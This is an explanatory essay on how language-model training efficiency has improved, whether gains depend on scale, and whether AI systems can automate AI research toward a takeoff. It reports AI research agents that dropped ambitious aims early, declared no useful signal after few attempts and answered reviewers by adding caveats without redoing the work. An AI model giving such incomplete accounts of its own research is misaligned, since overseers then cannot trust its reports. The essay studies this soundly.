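A language model's efficiency at predicting text is a single measure, so an idea that makes training 32 times as efficient should show up in full, but it shows up at once only in the record of the best developer. Suppose ten developers adopt the idea six months apart. The geometric mean of their efficiencies then doubles every year for five years, even though there was only one idea and each developer got the full gain on adopting it. Staggered adoption can easily look like a steady trend when a formula is fitted to models from hundreds of papers.

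Steady growth in computation can have the same effect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that much of the measured progress may depend on how large training runs have become, rather than on how many new ideas arrived each year. Suppose the gain from a method doubles whenever training runs become ten times as large. The computation behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the method's gain would grow by about 53% a year without any further ideas. Someone comparing new models with the old method would see a steady exponential, but would see no algorithmic progress if the baseline were an early model that already used the new method.

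Hardware may set the pace of discovery too. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms?*, Hanson suggests that researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but lack the computing power to explore most of them. Steady improvement in chips would then let researchers test more of these ideas and find ones that work at a steady rate. On either explanation, the smooth trend comes partly from the growth of computing power, so it might not continue with a fixed stock of chips.

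## Which innovations produced the efficiency gains

Steady overall gains in efficiency can hide a few large innovations, so researchers have to test changes in method individually to find them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained language models with old and new methods to see how much of the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 they could explain. The Transformer accounted for most of the gain they could explain.

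### Taking a small model apart

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system and measure the effect. They changed one component at a time in a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, readjusted the learning rate, and compared how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss.

Most changes improved training efficiency by less than 2×. The largest of these gains, 1.87×, came from normalising the signals inside the network (rescaling them to a standard size) before each layer instead of after it. Replacing SGD, an older rule for adjusting the parameters, with the newer AdamW gained 1.67×. A better way of encoding each word's position gained 1.44×, and a newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, gained 1.17×. Three common schedules for changing the learning rate during training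 differed by less than 5%.

Together these improvements achieved much less than their separate gains suggest. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7×. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of only 7.9× when they compared the complete modern model with an LSTM. For four components that developers changed after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×.

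Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit one another. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it in a modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, removing one part of a modern Transformer may reduce performance by more than adding that part originally improved it. Multiplying the gains from separate ablations therefore tends to overstate the combined effect of many small ideas.

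These figures are rough. The 1.33× figure comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7×. Both are far smaller than 22,000×.

Some improvements are hard to test on such small models, so the group took estimates from other research. Mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece of text through only part of the network, might give a gain of 2×, better training data up to 3×, and better tokenisers, which split text into pieces for the model, about 1.6×. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives a total of about 76×, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

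### Transformers against LSTMs

An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward, while a Transformer processes a whole passage at once and calculates how strongly each piece bears on the others. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at many sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. To each kind they fitted the formula

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

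Here L is the loss, C is the computation used in training and A is a constant. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as C increases.

For the modern Transformer α is 0.093, and for the LSTM it is 0.067. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore removes about 19% of the remaining avoidable loss for a Transformer and about 14% for an LSTM. The difference compounds, so the Transformer's efficiency advantage grows with the size of the training run. The advantage was 7.9× at the loss the group used for its ablations, 29× at a lower loss, and about 77× when extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2017.

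An innovation like this is scale-dependent, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. The four later components seem to be scale-invariant, giving the same gain at every scale. A Transformer without them has an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's. AdamW's advantage over SGD also stayed roughly constant.

### Chinchilla and the reconstructed total

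The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. With ten times the computation, a developer who followed this advice would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each. Developers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it.

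Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain rather than measuring it, and they assumed that DeepMind's formula is correct. The older rule wasted little compute at first, when training runs were small. By their equations, switching to the new rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 for a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and about 7 for a run of 10²³. They don't know which rule the developers of each historical model followed, so the calculation shows only what the switch could have contributed.

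They then extrapolated everything to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the typical size of a notable training run in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the table also gives each one in doublings, which can be added together.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
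| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The last 2.6× is roughly the 2× from mixture of experts multiplied by the 1.33× from the four newer components. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× the group set out to explain. Better data, better tokenisers, many small untested innovations and errors in the extrapolation may account for some of the difference.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been less steady than the smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. They think future progress may also depend on new architectures. This is the best measured evidence for the view that step insights matter most. But it rests on one large idea, the Transformer, and one correction to a rule that was then only two years old. We can't tell from one such idea how often others arrive, or whether AI research could have reached the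 same performance another way.

The reconstruction also shows that the gain from a step insight can arrive gradually. At the smallest scale tested, a Transformer without the newer components was only about six times as efficient as the LSTM. That was still a larger gain than any other change brought, but most of the factor of 352 appeared in the years after the Transformer's introduction in 2017, as developers built larger models.

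### One idea that looks like many

Suppose a developer has no new ideas and trains the same kind of Transformer every year, always with mixture of experts, making each training run 4.1 times as large as the last. According to Gundlach and colleagues, these models become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs. They are always twice as efficient as dense Transformers (the same models without mixture of experts), so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

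A single insight combined with a steady supply of new chips can therefore look like a series of improvements. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend may correctly predict the advantage over LSTMs but be wrong to expect any improvement on today's models.

It is less clear how much this effect inflated the 22,000× estimate. One commenter on Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that the estimate is based on many models from after 2018. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same amount of computation, the statistical method should show no progress between them. But the commenter conceded that computation and date are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy. Byrnes reports that Anson Ho, who led the work on the estimate, has endorsed the main point about scale dependence.

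Ho and colleagues' later study of AI benchmarks has the same limitation. They assume that better methods add the same amount of ability at every level of computation. They recognise that the gain might grow with computation, but leave that question to future work.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest extrapolation is from training runs of around 10¹⁷ operations to runs about 100,000 times larger, so a small error in the exponents causes a large error in the estimated total gain. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they didn't fix any measured point, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

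The total has also changed between versions of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues gave it as 6,930×, about twice the present figure, in the summary for a 2026 machine-learning conference. The share from the two scale-dependent changes went from close to 90% to 88%, and it stays above half in all their tests of the exponents. The finding that the Transformer dominates the changes counted is therefore more secure than the size of the total.

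Even that finding assumes that the LSTM was tested fairly. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs. The group found that training choices can matter a great deal. A standard LSTM recipe recommends dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but leaving it out lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Similar discoveries at larger sizes could shrink the Transformer's lead. Researchers long considered SGD far worse for training Transformers than newer rules, until some found settings that closed most of the gap.

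The line between scale-dependent and scale-invariant changes is also uncertain. The exponents of the older and newer Transformers differ only slightly, at 0.089 and 0.093. If that difference is real and persists in much larger runs, the efficiency gain from the newer components would be roughly 1.7 times as large at 2023 scale as in the experiments.

Mixture of experts may be a more important case. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found much larger gains than the 2× in the reconstruction. One estimates 7× at 10²² operations and the other 20× at 10²⁰, and in both the gain keeps growing with scale. The two figures don't agree well. But if mixture of experts is scale-dependent, the scale-invariant changes that Gundlach's group counted account for about 0.4 doublings rather than 1.4.

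### Smaller tests that point another way

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) had already proposed that some innovations depend on scale and others don't. Its estimates, based on published results, show the same broad pattern: 20–50× for the Transformer, 7–11× for mixture of experts, and about 1.7× for each of two scale-invariant improvements. The 11× estimate is especially doubtful because it comes from comparing the training times of two companies' models, which also differed in their chips and many other methods.

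They were more optimistic than Gundlach's group and argued that language models would still improve if the world's computing power stopped growing, through innovations that work at any scale. They tested this on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 in the table means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
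|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention hardly changes the number of operations, but it moves less data inside the chip, which cut training time by about a fifth in the smaller model and a third in the larger one.

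Multiplying the separate gains from the first three improvements gives 3.65× in the smaller model, close to the measured 3.48×. Gundlach's group, by contrast, found that multiplying separate gains greatly overstates the combined gain. The results may differ because Sanderson and colleagues added improvements to an older design, while Gundlach's group mostly removed them from a modern one. If so, small ideas may combine better than the ablations suggest.

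Yet the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is evidence against the claim that these improvements work equally well at any scale. If the decline continued, they would help little in the largest models. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models were trained for only 50,000 steps, while full training of the larger one takes about 600,000. Some of the gain may have come from faster early learning, which would have mattered less by the end of full training.

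The two attention methods showed the opposite trend. Both made the smaller model markedly less efficient to train and had almost no effect on the larger one. This trend is consistent with either method helping at a still larger scale, but the experiments don't show that it does. Small tests can therefore mislead. A researcher who tested only the smaller model would have rejected both methods, although multi-query attention has since become standard in several large models because it makes them much faster to use.

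### The missing data and Byrnes's smaller estimate

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, have increased training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He relies largely on experiments by Gundlach's group and admits he has no experience training language models.

He first estimated 3–5×, then raised the figure after readers listed many newer methods that the experiments had not covered. One was Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters that one reader credits with about 2× on its own. One of the paper's researchers replied that the study was meant to explain progress up to 2023, so it leaves out Muon and reinforcement learning. The study's small total for scale-invariant changes therefore can't show that small improvements have run out.

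Byrnes puts several other kinds of progress in separate categories. Some methods let models handle much longer texts. Others fit the software to particular chips. That work never ends because the chips keep changing, but its gains are limited because software can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. Reinforcement learning and tools give models new abilities that a measure of efficiency may not capture. Better training data is the last category.

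He uses a small model called nanochat to check whether these categories fit together. It matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the factor of 600 might consist of

- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning methods
- 2.5× from fitting the software to the hardware
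- 8× from better data

Byrnes chose these guesses to fit the total. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a similar 700-fold reduction in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss entirely to algorithmic progress. But if Byrnes is roughly right, software and data together improved 100-fold in seven years, doubling about every 13 months. These gains all came after the Transformer, and at the modest scale of GPT-2. They suggest that many improvements, if better data counts as one, can still add up without another idea as big as the Transformer.

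Others also give data a large role. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, attributes progress between 2022 and 2024 largely to larger models and more data, and finds that new algorithms have begun to contribute more since then. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han compare the progress from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, with improvements in training data over a similar period. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Developers now start from scrapes of the whole web and train classifiers to predict which pages will improve a model. On what Patel and Han call a naive reading of the comparison, better data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

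Data improvements of this kind tend to be incremental. Developers extract text more cleanly, remove duplicates and filter out bad pages, and none of these steps is a breakthrough like the Transformer. If data contributed as much as these essays suggest, Gundlach's group has overstated how concentrated progress was. Such an error is likely because the group measures progress by how well a model predicts a fixed collection of text, and better data may help a model solve problems without much improving those predictions. However, Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped small training runs but became harmful with enough computation, so gains from data can also depend on scale.

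In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that inside a leading company small improvements of about 1.2× are frequent, medium ones of about 2× come sometimes, and very large ones of about 10× come "every once in a while". About 13 small improvements equal one very large one, so which kind contributes more depends on how rare the very large ones are, which Amodei doesn't say. Byrnes doubts Amodei's estimate of the overall pace, about 4× a year, and suspects that it counts some hardware improvements twice.

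Byrnes takes the small gains as weak support for a sudden takeoff. If developers get near the best possible performance of an approach soon after they adopt it, researchers who discovered the new kind of AI he expects would quickly get most of what it could do. A sceptic can also use this to support the first premise, that each approach yields ever less, because little improvement would be left to find within the approach. Both conclusions assume that the list of improvements since 2018 is nearly complete.

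### Efficiency gains on a fixed stock of chips

In a software-only intelligence explosion, developers could still make some training runs larger by running them longer or using a bigger share of their chips, but they couldn't keep doing this for long. Once training runs stopped growing, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM and the benefit of Chinchilla scaling would stop growing too, so further gains would have to come from new ideas.

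In the reconstruction, only about 1.4 of the 11.7 doublings came from scale-invariant changes. These figures don't show that software would progress about an eighth as fast on fixed chips, because the reconstruction counts only a short list of published methods and leaves out most work on data. The comparison also excludes the Transformer's entire contribution, although a developer who switched from LSTMs at a fixed scale would still have gained a lot. Neither number is an estimate of r, because the reconstruction doesn't measure research input.

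Forethought makes a fairer comparison, using the paper's first version. As training runs grew between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have risen about 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so progress since its introduction would look far slower.

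If the same research effort had produced half as many doublings, estimates of r would be half as large. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, all below the threshold for accelerating progress. This is only an illustration, because the correction comes from language models and may not apply to the subfields Ho and Whitfill studied. Eth and Davidson's range for r already includes an allowance for fixed chips, but scale dependence gives a concrete reason for such an allowance, which could be large.

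Cunningham and colleagues show an extreme case with a simple model. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the amount of computation used for training, and let capability be T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until T grows. In this model, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could keep inventing better algorithms without making AI more capable.

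They also suggest why the real situation may be less severe. Developers may have found so many methods that favour large training runs because they expected their runs to grow. They had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a strong reason to look for such methods, as some academic laboratories with little computing power already do. Nobody knows how many exist, and the record so far is weak evidence because it comes from years when computation grew rapidly.

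Forethought argues that scale dependence can count for or against a software-only explosion. Progress on fixed chips was probably slower than the usual trend suggests, which counts against one. But each increase in scale may also make new kinds of improvement possible. An explosion that began with training runs of 10³² operations might draw on many algorithms that are useless at 10²⁷. Automated researchers might then find more improvements than the past record suggests.

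Larger scale also makes good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a clumsy version would have beaten an LSTM by so much that its developers could hardly have missed it. Byrnes sees something similar in the history of Chinchilla scaling. The older scaling rule wasted little computation until training runs became huge, and researchers corrected it soon after the waste became important. In both cases, growing computation was partly responsible for progress that people usually credit to insight. Automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips would not have that help.

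## Can AI systems supply the next insights?

With a fixed stock of chips, further efficiency gains would have to come from new ideas, and during a takeoff AI systems would have to find most of them. They are already better than skilled people at much of the tuning in AI research, which means changing code or settings to raise the score on a fixed measure. They have also designed a few new methods within existing approaches. Nobody has documented an AI system inventing a new approach.

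### Tuning against a fixed score

Most experiments in automated AI research use the same loop. An AI system changes some code, a program scores the result, and the system tries again. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list many examples, including these:

| System | What it changes | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, 2025) | algorithms and code, through an evolutionary search among a language model's proposals | automatic tests of each candidate program |
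| Autoresearch (Andrej Karpathy, 2026) | the training code of a small Transformer | training loss or efficiency |
| NanoGPT speedrun (Prime Intellect, 2026) | the training settings of a small language model | training speed and model quality |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2026) | the code of the coding agents themselves | scores on two programming tests |
| AIDE2 (Weco, 2026) | the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop | scores on separate benchmarks |

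The AlphaEvolve paper reports improvements on mathematical and computing tasks, and Prime Intellect reports that its agents beat its human baseline. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE2 come closest to recursive self-improvement because they change the systems that do the work. But they change only the software around a language model, and Ord expects the gains from such fast loops to run out quickly while the model stays the same.

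Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* describes a tuning test that the company gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and is asked to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

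The company warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not represent a speed-up of real training. If the starting code uses 1% of a chip's capacity, a 52-fold improvement brings that to 52%, and no further change of this kind can double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about software that already uses half of a chip's capacity.

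The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative than the 52 alone, because it shows that Opus 4 had missed most of the possible gains and a better model found them. In the apple-picking comparison, each new model is a taller robot. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with new architectures, which take many resources to test.

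### New methods within an existing approach

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents had to find the method as well. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. On Anthropic's scale, 0% means the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of computation.

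The comparison favors the agents, because two people working forty-hour weeks would have put in only a tenth as many hours. But the agents' time cost only $22.50 an hour, and they designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The more serious limitation is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and a method has to work at that size before it can contribute to the next round of improvement.

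Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can judge what to do next. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and showed Claude models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

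These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose badly in one decision out of ten, a model's suggestion would be better than the researcher's choice in about a quarter of all decisions. A company that let a model make every decision would probably do worse than one that left them to its researchers.

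AI systems have written papers that passed peer review too. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Intology's Zochi had a paper accepted at a major conference on language research, though people helped to prepare the manuscript. Neither case is strong evidence that AI systems can supply new insights, because acceptance depends partly on chance. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if a different committee reviewed them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

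### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a test with no fixed score and no reliance on busy reviewers. They took the research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables and spreadsheets no longer resemble the data it was built for. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and graphics chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

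The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted the outcome expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

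The graders gave both papers clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the other got a 1. The graders found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify and the prose almost impossible to follow. One of them, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own, so a shortage of ideas wasn't the main problem. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found,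 and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

This habit would be especially damaging in a search for step insights, because an agent that gives up after one weak result in a small test would tend to throw away ideas like the Transformer.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the scores were so low that a moderate bias would hardly matter, and repeating one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

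They also see a way agents might learn to do better. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. The experiment's built-in reviewer correctly rejected every draft, but since both papers were bad, it may reject everything.

The result matters less for a takeoff if progress at leading companies comes mostly from tuning. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that progress comes from open-ended research and how much from raising well-defined scores.

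### Whether anything so far is a step insight

None of these results is a step insight. The supervision method comes closest, but it has not been shown to work on the largest models. Reports since October 2026 contain no better candidate. METR spent eleven weeks that autumn studying how AI affects research at Anthropic and concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

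This is weak evidence, because step insights are rare for people as well. If the whole field has one about every five years, any given year has roughly an 80% chance of bringing none. AI systems have done a substantial share of the research for at most about a year, so we would probably have seen no step insight from them even if they were as inventive as people.

We might also not hear about such an insight. McCandlish says Anthropic withheld the details of what is driving its faster progress because they are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A company would presumably be especially reluctant to publish an idea as valuable as the Transformer.

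Anthropic, whose staff can see inside a leading laboratory, argues that the lack of such ideas needn't hold AI back, because small improvements can keep it advancing. It says in *When AI builds itself* that "paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart", and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It adds that Claude is now very good at that kind of work.

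Yet the same article describes a future in which the claim about breakthroughs is right. More computation and data might not be able to produce the judgement of a great researcher. Getting past that obstacle would take a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the Transformer. Anthropic considers this future unlikely, because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve.

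Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the writer Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI systems to become good at finding ideas soon, given their progress in mathematics. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by Patel's account one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is similar to mathematics because researchers can check their answers and much of the work is persisting and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

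The analogy fits research whose results are quick to check. A computer can easily check a proof once the system has written it in a formal language, but the value of a new architecture may become clear only after a large training run. Patel's argument would be stronger if AI systems learned to predict the results of large runs from small ones.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way tuning could lead to insight. An AI system that is good only at raising benchmark scores might, without looking for a new paradigm, come across a method that lets models learn from very few examples or keep learning while people use them. That method would bring gains far beyond the benchmark. Nobody has reported such a discovery.

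### How strong the feedback has to be

AI systems can speed up research without having step insights, so how much they speed it up is a separate question. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15% for the self-improvement loop to sustain itself, and that each point has recently raised it by only about 9%. They derive the 15% from three quantities whose product must exceed 1, just as Burtsev's threshold number must.

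- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be threefold a year, which makes the return 1.
- The second quantity is the proportional increase in research effort when the best model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The third is the number of points that better algorithms add. They estimate it at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

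On these figures, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. With a return of 1, the next tripling takes the same time only if research effort has also tripled. To keep that pace, the 7 points must together triple research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

The 9% comes from comparing two models 16 points apart. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not found a clear benefit from AI for engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

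This estimate is probably too high, because research effort depends on computation for experiments as well as people's work. If labour counts for a third, a fourfold gain in its productivity multiplies research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the latest points have been worth more than the early ones, so the recent figure could be above the threshold even if the average is below it.

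The threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If effort grew fivefold while efficiency tripled, the return to research would be about 0.68 and the threshold about 23% per point.

In a METR note about the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They are most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They say an acceleration might fizzle out for several reasons, including the bottlenecks that sceptics emphasise, but that the evidence is not overwhelming for any of them.

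### What the laboratories' own figures measure

The figures companies publish about their own research measure different things, and most overstate AI's effect on progress. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

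In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what the eightfold figure would imply if the new code were as good as the old. If coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, their total output would grow by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8, under one standard economic formula. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the factor would be between 2.3 and 2.7. It would be lower still if Claude's code is longer than what people used to write for the same task.

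The fourfold gain in productivity comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, in which the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. A gain that large would require AI to help as much as if every employee did four hours of work in each hour, including the time they spend in meetings and thinking.

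People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR (2026) ran in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for some of the same developers, though the interval ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, the estimated cut was 4%. METR thinks these results understate the gain, because the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI tend to drop out of such experiments.

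In a May survey by METR (2026), technical workers said that AI made them three times as fast, at the median, but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the extra speed goes into work that matters less. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. METR's criticisms included the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

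Anthropic's most quoted figure is the share of its internal AI research and development that its AI systems do with people supervising only the general direction. That share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads", and it used its own models to rate the work.

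Having AI lead a quarter of the work is less than a quarter of the way to a takeoff. If the AI-led 26% took no time and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. For a larger speed-up, people would have to do their 74% faster with AI's help.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Progress at Anthropic does appear to have sped up by more than that. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main findings. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was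 not the cause.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Most of that contribution came from people using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI working on its own would soon matter more. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

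If this is right, a substantial acceleration happened without any known step insight from an AI system. That would support the view that many small improvements can speed up AI research. But a human idea could have contributed, and the public can't check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

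The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise a steady pace. Estimates of the speed-up rose quickly during the autumn, from 1.5 times or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to METR's figure of 1.9.

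Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold on this number for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches it when its models improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Because 1.9 is so close to 2 and the interval is so wide, the data can't settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

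METR's informal polls of staff provide a rough check against the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If these reports are accurate, the doubling would pass the threshold if the newer model were less than about 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the Epoch index, or less than 1.5 points ahead if labour counts for only a third of research effort. So even these high reports don't establish that the loop sustains itself.

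### Whether the speed-up will compound

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026, in a guest post on Noahpinion, that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Noahpinion summarises his argument in four points:

1. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
2. Diminishing returns mean that each gain in AI capability should speed up automated research by less than the one before.
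3. Faster progress will need exponentially more money and computing power.
4. The pace of AI progress shows no sign of increasing yet.

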